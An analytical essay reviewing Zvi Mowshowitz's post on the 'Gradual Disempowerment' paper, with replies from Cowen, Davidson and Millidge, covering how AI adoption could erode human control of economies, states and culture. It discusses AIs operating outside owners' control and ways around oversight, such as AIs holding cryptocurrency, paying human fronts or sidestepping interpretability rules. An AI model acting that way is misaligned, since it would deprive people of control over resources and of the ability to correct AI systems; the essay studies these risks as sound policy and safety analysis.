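# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI"

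## The paper under review and its argument

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is a long blog post from February 2025 in which the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews an academic paper on how people could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence without any AI system rebelling. Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked as a trader. According to the podcast Think Like A Game Designer, he now writes five times a week on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. On another podcast, Complex Systems, in the episode *Bet on it*, he offered "rogue journalist about AI" as a job description. He is in "violent super-agreement" with the paper. He thinks its conclusion is right, and that the case for that conclusion is stronger than the paper presents and doesn't need all of the paper's premises.

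The paper is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud posted in January 2025. A version appeared that July at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper has since come to represent a family of arguments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups it with several others as a new class and examines it as one of two examples.

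Older accounts of AI catastrophe usually describe a fairly sudden event in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and take over. The standard defence is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Its narrowest form is user alignment, where an AI does what its user or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that user alignment is not enough. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover or AIs conspiring to seize power.

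The argument depends on AI continuing to improve at the jobs people do until it is the more competitive choice in most of them. It does not require a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across cognitive work, or to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds them.

### The six claims

The paper's argument is a chain of six claims, which run roughly as follows:

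1. People depend on large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which human action shapes and which produce outcomes that no one person decides. At present these systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
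3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence events and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe, the field's term for a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, of which extinction is only one form.

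The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which relies on a reading of history in the second, that societal systems serve people largely because they need people. If governments instead treated citizens well mainly because of constitutions, elections and common decency, automation would leave all of those in place, and the problem would shrink to the familiar one of looking after people who have lost their jobs. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that these explicit levers work as well as they do because even a government that ignores its voters still needs them to work. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

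This claim is difficult to test. The authors remark that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. This may explain why the danger gets so little attention, but it also means that nobody has observed what happens when people are no longer needed. The authors therefore rely on a mechanism for each system and some partial precedents.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. The two figures are connected because firms pay people for work they need done, people spend their pay on things they want, and firms that want the money have to make those things. People influence this loop explicitly when they switch brands, quit a job or refuse a task. They also influence it implicitly, because the demand for their labour gives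 them money to spend and gives employers and governments a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

Earlier machines broke the loop only in places. A power loom put weavers out of work, but there were other jobs that looms could not do. An AI that can stand in for human thinking in general could take the new jobs as well. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and production would follow the money towards whoever still had it, which might mean other firms, governments, or automated businesses buying chips and electricity. (People who own the AI would still have an income, which is roughly where the economist Tyler Cowen pressed his objection.)

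Many economists would object to the argument earlier than that. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so there should always be some wage at which it pays to hire a human. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that employing people has costs besides wages. He tells 80,000 Hours that nobody wants to employ twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. They are unreliable and need supervision, and the law forbids it anyway. Adults could come to look the same beside machines. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person, so nobody could live on the wage a human would get. Wiblin also thinks economists have good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take quite a while, and Duvenaud's answer doesn't settle how long.

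On this view, affection for people would not stop the process either. Duvenaud imagines a society where everyone would like to keep humans in important jobs, but where putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation seems like letting a child on a school visit do it. A hospital that insisted on human surgeons would risk its patients' lives, and a firm that insisted on human managers would lose to one that did not. The authors expect the same pressure in government and culture, with those who yield to it eventually displacing those who resist.

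### Culture

The cultural mechanism is the least familiar, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing it. People steer culture explicitly when they decide what to read, repeat, teach or condemn. An older, cruder check works implicitly. Ideas used to need human minds to survive, so beliefs that destroyed the people who held them tended to die out too, even if nobody recognised them as harmful.

Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The example is loose, because the strictest rules bound only the sect's spiritual elite, and the Cathars died out because of a crusade and then the Inquisition, not a shortage of children. Still, a creed that forbids fighting is at a disadvantage against one that preaches crusades, which is the kind of selection between cultures he has in mind.

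He thinks this check has already weakened, because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture, so a bad norm no longer quickly ruins the group that adopts it. AI would weaken it further. Systems that write, argue and talk to one another could spread ideas whose survival no longer depends on the welfare of the people who hold them. People are also spending more of their time talking to machines, and whoever shapes how a popular chatbot frames a controversy comes close to setting the default answer. Even a critic, Tom Davidson, found this part persuasive. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls it "a great point" that cultural evolution has so far stayed within the range where people remain economically productive, and therefore alive.

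Culture also provides the easiest example of the fourth claim, that AI may strengthen incentives that are already bad. Duvenaud says that viewers of short clickbait videos often regret the time they spend on them, and that producers know what they are making but would lose their audience if they switched to something more worthwhile. If every producer had an obedient AI, the videos would get better at holding attention. Neither viewers nor producers would have chosen this result, even though each AI was aligned with its user.

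### The state

Citizens control states explicitly by voting, protesting and going to court, and implicitly by being useful. States are funded largely by taxes on people's work, and they need officials to carry out policy and soldiers and police to enforce it. Any of these people can stall or refuse. Troops ordered to fire on a crowd, for example, may refuse because they have relatives in it. If the work of taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police is automated, a ruler can lose the public's cooperation with little consequence.

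Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because free, property-owning citizens made for faster growth. In Wiblin's summary, liberal democracy is a recent exception that appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution, probably not by coincidence, and spread because countries that educated their people and shared power with them became richer and better armed. If AI does the producing and the fighting, that advantage disappears. It may even reverse, since a government that has to placate a large population with no work and plenty of time to protest could fall behind one that restricts its people.

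Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. Political scientists use the term for countries whose governments live on income from a resource, typically oil, rather than on taxing their citizens. Such governments have less need to bargain with the public and often give it less say. Profits from AI could fund governments in the same way.

The comparison with rentier states gives some support to the direction of the effect, but leaves open how far it would go in a state that needed almost nobody. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil and has remained one, so oil money does not by itself undo institutions that are already strong. But Norwegians still pay heavy taxes and staff their own ministries and army, and even the most autocratic oil state needs many people to keep it running.

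### Why one system may not rescue another

The authors think that anyone who relies on the economy, the state and culture to keep each other in check underestimates how much they depend on each other. If the economy stops serving people, voters can tell the state to step in, and if the state misbehaves, a hostile public culture can rein it in. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings friendlier rules and more profit. States could also use AI to influence what people believe, which would make it harder for the public to organise against companies or the state.

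Their clearest example is redistribution. If AI does most paid work, the natural response is for the government to tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This repairs household budgets, but it also makes people depend on a single payer that doesn't need them, instead of on many employers who did. The economic problem becomes a political one just when citizens have lost much of their hold over the state. Redistribution could still be worth having, but it works only while the state stays aligned, and it makes losing control of the state much worse.

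Duvenaud adds that the politics of such a country could turn nasty. People who earn a living by making things can succeed without making their neighbours worse off, but if everybody lives on state payments from a fixed pot, getting ahead means persuading the government to favour your group over the others. He compares the citizens to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because people could also campaign together for a bigger pot.

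The fifth claim is more than a remark about complexity because all three systems would come to depend less on people at about the same time and for the same reason. People therefore could not rely much on one system to protect them if another failed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper considers two kinds of disempowerment, which differ in how bad the outcome would be. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and perhaps become much richer, but their share of influence shrinks as the AI-run part of the world outgrows them. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. A reader could accept the first and doubt the second.

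Duvenaud's account of how one might lead to the other begins with prosperity. In the interview excerpts that accompany Robert Wiblin's summary, he expects services and most goods to become far cheaper, and thinks people might enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes once the economy has doubled enough times for something basic, perhaps land or energy, to run short. A family living on an acre would then be occupying space that could support millions of artificial minds, and the government or others in the wider economy might come to regard this as "criminally decadent". People's incomes could be higher than ever and still not keep up with the price of the land they lived on.

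This is the most speculative part of the argument. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk" story for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever, since keeping them alive might be very cheap and property rights might hold. But he argues that they would be very vulnerable, because they would depend on the restraint of a system they neither ran nor understood. Relative disempowerment is therefore much better supported than absolute disempowerment. It follows fairly directly from the first five claims if AI does displace people across the board, whereas absolute disempowerment also requires scarcity and the failure of whatever protections people had kept.

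### Forerunners and the kind of evidence

Parts of the argument predate the paper. The paper quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* described humanity "going out with a whimper" as misaligned AI took over more of its affairs. It also quotes a 2023 taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which includes harms from automated processes that nobody in particular is responsible for.

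Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an account of why societal systems have served people until now and how the failures might reinforce one another. They argue from mechanisms and historical comparison, without a model of how much automation would tip a state or an economy. They suggest some remedies but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They call the risk "substantial" without giving a probability. Duvenaud later gave his own estimate in the interview recorded in August 2025. Wiblin reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This is Duvenaud's personal judgement and doesn't come from any calculation in the paper.

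## What Mowshowitz accepts, changes and adds

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment a substantial risk, but Mowshowitz calls it the baseline, meaning he expects it to happen unless people find some way to prevent it. If nothing more dramatic goes wrong first and developers succeed at user alignment, he expects people to hand power to AIs voluntarily, little by little, until AIs control the future and an ever-larger share of its real resources. He thinks humans probably would not survive that for long.

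Mowshowitz doesn't predict that gradual disempowerment will end humanity. He thinks an alignment failure could kill everyone sooner and faster, and he closes the post by saying that getting to face gradual disempowerment at all is the good scenario. He gives no probability for either outcome.

Mowshowitz also assumes more about AI than Kulveit and colleagues do. Their argument requires only that AI keep improving steadily, whereas he assumes it will become superintelligent and outperform people at essentially everything. Some of his extra confidence comes from that assumption, not from a better argument. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming could accept the paper's argument and still reject his version of it.

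### Phase 1 and Phase 2

Mowshowitz says he had been trying to make this argument for a while, with little success. One label he tried was the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people lose unless they solve alignment, defend against catastrophic misuse and avoid a range of related failures. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where they need a stable arrangement that keeps them in effective control of the future even though AI is increasingly more capable than they are.

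Mowshowitz expects Phase 2 to go badly by default because of the competitive pressure the paper describes. Handing work or decisions to an AI makes sense for each person who does it, but it leaves people as a whole with less control. He allows that people could instead use Phase 2 to give up control on purpose and try to engineer a future that is still good for humans. But he has yet to see a proposal for such a "succession" with much chance of avoiding human extinction, and he thinks the odds are especially bad if people lose control without meaning to.

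The names "Phase 1" and "Phase 2" suggest a sequence, and one commenter on the post worried that readers would think they should solve alignment before turning to Phase 2. The commenter argued that Phase 2 pressures are already complicating Phase 1. For example, some people who work on AI feel patriotic about it and want their country to get to AGI first, while overestimating how much control they have over the process.

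This seems right, and Mowshowitz's own views support it. He expects the major labs to take a risky approach to alignment because they will be racing and won't have time for a better one. Soon afterwards, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he described three kinds of threat: people doing bad things on purpose, AIs doing bad things nobody intended, and locally good choices adding up to a bad result. The strategy paper he was reviewing limited the third to rivalry between states. He would extend it to competition in general, and he noted that the threats interact. The two phases are probably best read as two conditions for a good outcome, which people may have to meet at the same time.

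### His changes to the six claims

Mowshowitz endorses the paper's six claims but thinks the conclusion doesn't need all of them. He doesn't say which are unnecessary, but judging by his comments, the easiest to drop would be the first, that societal systems are currently fairly well aligned with what people want. He thinks they often serve people terribly, but that modern economies produce such a large surplus that "even doing a terrible job is good enough". His disagreement with the paper is smaller than it sounds, since *Gradual Disempowerment* states in a footnote that it isn't claiming the systems satisfy people completely or in every case.

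If surplus is what lets people survive bad institutions, it could also let a far richer world support them for a long time, even with worse institutions. In *Dos Capital*, a post from around the turn of 2026, Mowshowitz accepts that with AI wealth on that scale, a very small tax could keep every living person in comfort, but he worries that people would no longer be able to collect it.

His larger change concerns how citizens keep influence over the state. The paper puts much weight on the link between taxation and representation, which Mowshowitz thinks is less crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's "47%". In 2012 Romney, then running for US president, told donors that 47% of Americans paid no income tax and would vote for his opponent no matter what. Presumably the point is that those people could still vote, and politicians still had to take them into account.

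Mowshowitz argues that ordinary people can make trouble by striking, voting, rebelling or not turning up to work. This constrains even dictators, who have to keep their people alive and fit to produce and fight, and who risk an uprising if they go too far. Dictators have still often governed appallingly, which he takes as proof that systems can go badly wrong even while they depend on humans.

Mowshowitz says the most important thing missing from the third claim is people's power to rebel physically. This is a fair criticism of the one-paragraph claim, but the full paper discusses that power, so he is changing the emphasis rather than filling a gap. The section of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the security apparatus describes revolution as the population's last resort, and argues that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. It also says that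 a government cannot antagonise its own forces, or the part of the population they come from, too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The paper also lists strikes among the ways people steer the economy and predicts that unions will lose their leverage.

But the emphasis affects when citizens would lose influence over the state. If tax mattered most, they would start losing it as soon as wages shrank as a share of income. If the ability to rebel and withhold work matters most, they keep some influence for as long as governments need human police, soldiers and electricians, which depends on robots as well as software. Mowshowitz would probably reply that AIs far better than humans at persuasion could make a rebellion hard to organise well before robots could put one down. He may be right, but that is a separate assumption, and he gives no argument for it.

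Mowshowitz mostly agrees with the remaining claims and goes further. The fourth is that AI may follow bad incentives more effectively than people did, to which he adds a selection effect. People respond to incentives imperfectly, and their scruples and habits soften the result. Competing AIs that underperform are replaced, so less and less remains to soften the effects of bad incentives.

### The seventh claim

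Tyler Cowen's response persuaded Mowshowitz that the paper's argument had an unstated premise, which he added as a seventh claim. The claim is that AIs, and the organisations they run, will increasingly not be under the direct control of any human owner. Individuals, groups, companies and governments will set them up to act autonomously because that is more efficient, and those who refuse will lose to those who don't. Preventing this would take active coordination, which he thinks would be very difficult.

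He describes the claim as "not explicitly in the paper". That is about half right, because Kulveit and colleagues already describe the competitive mechanism. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that cede control to AIs, and they doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour anyway, given its speed and scale. They also mention that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", citing a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

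The paper treats firms ceding control to AI as one of several pressures towards adopting it, and mentions AIs that own themselves only in passing, as a possibility. Mowshowitz makes the loss of owners' control a general rule, and his conclusion depends on it. This is useful because it shows critics which premise to challenge. Someone could accept that AI will do nearly all the work but still hold that its owners will remain in charge, so that they, at least, would keep their influence. The next section examines whether owners will lose control.

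According to Mowshowitz, the scenario also doesn't require AIs to be misaligned, to disobey or misunderstand their instructions, to revolt, or to collude against humans, as people usually expect in stories about AI catastrophe. It would be enough for every competing company to have an AI that was told to make as much money as possible for it and left free to do so.

"Misaligned" here means only that the AIs are aligned with their users but not with the interests of humanity in general. The term doesn't cover an AI that would refuse to help its user displace other people.

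### The remedies and his objections

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems. Mowshowitz thinks none would be enough, but he would still try several.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes quite specific measurements. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AIs, and how much AIs spend without supervision. The paper also suggests measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand their own laws. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do if they found a problem. That's a reasonable question, but he undervalues measurement. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment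 is about whether it is happening, and governments are unlikely to agree on costly action against something they cannot detect.

He most favours a progressive tax on AI revenue, which would pay for redistribution and for subsidies to keep people involved in key sectors. He says governments currently do the opposite by taxing human labour heavily, and he would eventually scrap income tax on most or all human labour. But he doubts that anyone could define the tax base. Once people do most things under AI direction, nearly all income is AI income in some sense, and firms could disguise it as human income. He also wonders how the politics of such a tax would work and whether it would last. He expects it to be tricky but says "yes we should try".

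Mandatory human oversight fares worse. The paper suggests requiring it for critical decisions and restricting AIs from owning assets or taking part in markets. Mowshowitz's objections are mostly practical:

- The rules would be expensive, and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.
- AIs online could hold cryptocurrency, or pay a person to act as a front, which many people would happily do.
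- The human overseer may not understand the decision, will often be the slowest part of the process, and knows that arguing with the AI is a good way to get replaced.

All of this depends on the AI falling short of true superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubts that governments could meaningfully enforce such rules against a superintelligence.

Cultural norms against overly autonomous AI bind only humans, who would have strong incentives to break them. The norms could hold only if people could see violations and punish them in ways that hurt.

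The suggestions for strengthening human influence include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems whose outputs people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates to advocate for people's interests at machine speed. Mowshowitz expects that requiring AI to be understandable will become increasingly burdensome, and that AIs will find ways around the requirement. He makes no separate case against delegates, although they most directly address his complaint about slow humans. He dismisses most of the suggestions together as vague and dependent on a fairly normal world. He assumes that people will do versions of all these things anyway, and that the central problems will remain.

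The last proposal, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", is more a research programme than a remedy. It would study how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of many interacting people and AIs. Mowshowitz reads this as an admission that nobody has a positive vision yet. He rules out two candidates himself. One is the current social contract, which he thinks makes no sense when most people cannot produce enough to justify the resources that keep them alive. The other is to have no rules and let everyone download the most powerful models.

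A general objection about coordination underlies the particular ones. Mowshowitz argues that stopping the deployment of AI would be far harder than pausing its development, which many people already think countries could never agree to do. Few organisations can build a frontier model, but every firm, ministry and household can use one, so controlling use would take much more intrusive rules. This comparison is persuasive for a general limit on AI but less so for narrow ones. A country could reserve its judgeships for humans without a treaty and without losing much trade, and the paper's remedies include similarly narrow limits.

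*Gradual Disempowerment* already concedes much of this. It says that limits on AI influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. It also acknowledges that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. It still concludes that intervention is currently possible, and expresses the hope that stopgaps will buy time for something better. Mowshowitz says only that avoiding the outcome won't be easy. The two positions differ mainly in how hopeful they are, since neither includes a plan that its holder expects to work.

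### The point of no return

If stopgaps are meant to gain time, it matters how much time there is. Mowshowitz distinguishes two kinds of doom, the moment when everybody dies and the point of no return, which may come years earlier. At that point humanity is "drawing dead", a poker term for a player who is still in the hand but cannot win whatever cards come next. He thinks the point of no return is partly a matter of degree, but that it still makes sense to speak of a time after which no plausible path leads back to human control.

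Mowshowitz takes his timelines largely from other people. He quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1–5 years away and extinction 10–20 years away. The gap exists because robotics is hard, so AIs might win economically, or gain a hold over people's minds, long before they could run the physical world without human help. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He also mentions Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who thought gradual disempowerment might take 5–10 years, and adds that the point of no return could easily come sooner. The process is "gradual" relative to a sudden takeover, but on these estimates it could all happen within a decade.

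He then goes further and says the right figure might be zero. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, which meant it could not be recalled. Mowshowitz thought it "not impossible" that humanity already had no way out that it was plausibly willing to take. Including willingness makes the point of no return depend on politics as much as on technology. A drastic international clampdown might still have worked, but he doubted anyone would choose it.

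These forecasts date from February 2025 and rest on personal judgement. Counted from then, Dalrymple's window for losing control runs from early 2026 to early 2030, and his window for extinction from 2035 to 2045. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Critch made a similar two-stage forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth, most likely between 2030 and 2040, in a way that led to its extinction, with the last survivors dying in the decade after.

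The dates for the point of no return are mostly untestable, unlike those for extinction, because by definition nothing visible has to happen when that point passes. People still seemed to be in charge at the end of 2026, but that isn't evidence for or against Dalrymple's estimate. The remark about r1 is similarly hard to test, since a successful effort to bring AI under control would refute it but continued normality could not, however long it lasted.

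### Since February 2025

Mowshowitz's main view changes little in *Dos Capital*, his response to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that if AI and robots replace all labour, wealth will accumulate without limit among those who invest best, and that heavy taxes on it may be needed. Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thinks they have picked the wrong problem. He wants to know why humans would still have the wealth before asking how they would divide it. He expects AIs to end up with the capital, and objects that Cowen's suggestions for funding redistribution would tax people but not AIs, which would speed up disempowerment.

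Mowshowitz is also blunter about what losing leverage would mean. He says that once people without capital can neither earn a living nor threaten anyone, whatever they receive is charity, even if it comes from the government. He doubts that voters would remain among the main sources of power once they had no economic or military weight, which repeats his argument about rebellion.

Mowshowitz presumes by default that AIs would take control, but he is more open than before to the possibility of "some limited human group" keeping it, even over superintelligent AIs. That group would then decide everyone else's fate. He expects that most such groups would share some of the wealth but keep the power. For most people this might feel much like gradual disempowerment, but it would be power concentration, and the seventh claim would have failed for at least a few owners.

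## Would people still own and control the AIs?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people would keep enough control and a good deal of ownership. He responded to the paper in February 2025 in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was "very far from convinced". The post is only a few paragraphs long, so giving the strongest version of his case requires filling in some steps.

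### Cowen's objections and Mowshowitz's replies

Cowen begins by asking when humans were ever in control. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and his colleague Robin Hanson worries that no reliable competitive process steers cultural change either. People have prospered for centuries anyway, so he argues that a lack of control would hardly ruin them now.

Mowshowitz agrees that no single body was in charge. He replies that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, still shaped events more than anything else did, because those in power needed people's cooperation and people eventually replaced systems that failed them badly enough. He adds that Cowen's premise makes matters worse. If impersonal incentives shaped events, people did well because those incentives happened to favour them, and AI changes the incentives. This is a good reply, because Cowen objects to the word "control"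 and the paper's mechanism doesn't depend on it.

Cowen next points out that the paper isn't about a few rich people owning all the AI. He expects AI to be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership", because people were already cloning DeepSeek's models for very little money. Mowshowitz says this is the world that worries him. In it, everyone has a superintelligence that obeys only its user, and companies and governments have stronger ones. His seventh claim is that competition pushes all of them to let the AIs run unsupervised, and he thinks people would end up controlled by the AIs they own.

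He also expects many people to make their AIs fully independent on purpose, and suggests that an economist might look at the history of slavery. He doesn't explain why, but presumably he means that some slaveholders found it profitable to let enslaved people hire themselves out and keep part of their earnings, and a few used that money to buy their freedom.

Cowen argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, with or without AI. He says this hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals, because people don't collude enough. He doubts that AIs in China and America would collude much either, so he expects "checks and balances forever".

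Mowshowitz answers that the paper never assumes collusion, and cites a commenter who noticed that the word doesn't appear in it. He thinks rivalry among AIs would make people less safe, because no AI would be in charge either, and none could hold back a competition that was using up what humans need to live. He thinks humans are the ones who would have to collude, against the AIs, and expects them to find that very hard.

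### Does harm require collusion?

Mowshowitz says that Cowen seems to misunderstand the paper, which is only partly fair. Cowen does write as though the paper's argument depended on the AIs conspiring, and it doesn't. But he may mean that it should, because weakness alone doesn't ruin people today. A retired woman with savings produces nothing, and any coalition of stronger people could rob her. She is safe partly because shops compete for her money, and if one cheats her she can go to another. On this reading, Cowen is claiming that it takes collusion to harm somebody who has money to spend, and pointing out that the paper doesn't mention collusion doesn't answer him.

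Mowshowitz's better answer is that competition alone can disempower people. Farmers didn't conspire against working horses. They bought tractors one at a time, and soon there was little work left for horses. But people, unlike horses, can have savings. Competition can take away a person's wages without anyone colluding, but her property is safer, because somebody has to seize it, change the law or find a way to drain it. Mowshowitz seems right about labour, and Cowen has a reasonable case about property, though it is still an open question whether property would be enough.

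### Living off capital

Tom Davidson makes the case for property in more detail than Cowen. Suppose AI does all the work and human wages disappear. If AIs earn no wages either, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners wouldn't need to be shrewd investors, because their AIs could invest for them.

If AIs did earn wages, Davidson thinks they might not keep much. People can quickly build more computing power and run more AIs on it, so competition among AIs could push their pay down to the cost of running them. (Thomas Malthus argued similarly that population growth would hold human workers at subsistence.) If AIs still earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

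This protects fewer people than Cowen has in mind. Davidson says only a small fraction of humans would own significant capital, and he expects economic power to become heavily concentrated among them. For everyone else, he suggests the state could use taxes on AI to give each person a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. That would partly address the paper's worry about depending on a single payer, since the state would not have to redistribute every year.

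In the subsistence step, Mowshowitz writes that AIs will be to us as we are to monkeys. Monkeys survive because many people want them to and because people are currently rich enough to indulge that wish. Checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive or give them what they want.

Davidson answered a different monkey comparison from a commenter on his own post, though he did not answer Mowshowitz's. The commenter said that the subsistence argument proves too much, since humans breeding down to subsistence would not have made monkeys any safer. Davidson replied that AIs earning only subsistence could save nothing, so people would hold all the spare money and the economy would produce for them. No part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys. The commenter objected that some businesses earn more than their running costs and reinvest the difference, and Davidson conceded that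 AI pay probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence.

His answer also works against Mowshowitz's version, to a limited extent. Monkeys never owned anything, including humans. The comparison fits only if people have already lost their property, so it can't be a reason to expect that they will lose it.

### What a title is worth

Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that people in the United States and Britain tend to regard property rights as very stable, but that both property rights and taxes on AI exist only because the state enforces them. Davidson asked why people would depend on the state any more than they do now. Another commenter answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, and it applies to Davidson's compulsory investment scheme too, because even if the state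 no longer had to pay people every year, it would have to refrain from taking the money back.

Kulveit also argued that people can receive an income in name but have little say over it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early monarchs had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the proceeds. The King now has almost no influence over them, though officials still collect them in his name.

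One reader objected that kings did not lose power through a subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up the rest of their power with those examples in mind. The reader thought this history looked more like an ordinary AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The objection is sound, so the Crown is a poor precedent for a peaceful loss of control. It still shows that a title can last for centuries after the power that came with it is gone.

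The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a more peaceful precedent in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which the paper cites. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100–200 years they were minor players at best, and in many countries this happened without violence. Millidge thinks they missed the new wealth because it came from factories and railways instead of farmland. He argues that an index fund would not solve the problem, because these funds mostly hold established companies, while the fastest growth comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily buy into.

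He also argues that growth would dilute the original owners' share of wealth. Suppose existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest. If each round creates far more wealth than existed before, the original owners' share shrinks by 1% a round and halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half in practice. If they captured half, five rounds would leave the original owners with about 3%. To keep their whole share, they would have to capture all the new wealth, which they could not do in an economy they didn't understand.

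Some readers pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average, and others replied that only a sliver of the old landowning class is left. A bigger problem with applying Millidge's history to AI is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people. Industrialists had their own ambitions and a legal right to the factories they built, while the machines in those factories never came to own them. Another reader argued that if alignment were solved, owners would keep most of their share, as if aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital in the industrial revolution had also had that percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Millidge's history is therefore good evidence that today's owners could lose out to new ones, but much weaker evidence that the new owners would be AIs.

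Millidge disagrees with Mowshowitz here. He thinks investors have little practical control over managers, and would have less over AI managers that were faster and better informed. But he sees "little direct economic incentive" to build AIs that pursue their own long-term aims when firms could have ones that follow human wishes. Mowshowitz's seventh claim, that competition will push AIs out of their owners' control, depends on nearly the opposite being true. Millidge still expects some independent AIs to appear through mistakes, malice or gradual increases in autonomy. A reader told him he was underrating how valuable long-term agents would be. He also thinks people would probably live much better than today while their share of the economy shrank, so their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute.

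### Buying into the labs

The commenter who answered for Kulveit gave a simpler reason to doubt that people could live off their investments. Most people in the United States and Canada, the commenter said, had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, to which Mowshowitz responded in *Dos Capital*, Trammell and Patel similarly complained that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI but Americans could not do so through their retirement accounts.

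By December 2026 this was out of date for two of the three companies. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors. Many more people should become shareholders over time through index funds and retirement accounts. OpenAI was still private and had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

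So the legal barrier has turned out to be temporary, at least for these companies, but the public did arrive late. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already valued at $965 billion when it filed to list. Private investors had made the gains up to that point, which is roughly the pattern Millidge describes. Davidson's answer to the original complaint also still holds. Rules that keep ordinary people out of good investments keep AIs out at least as firmly, so they favour rich humans rather than AIs.

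### Two funds

An invented example may show which part of Mowshowitz's argument is secure. Two investment funds start out the same size. People supervise one, which earns 10% a year, while the owner of the other leaves every decision to an AI and earns 20%. After 20 years, the supervised fund has grown 6.7-fold and the delegated fund 38-fold. The supervised fund's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 15%, even though its owner is far richer.

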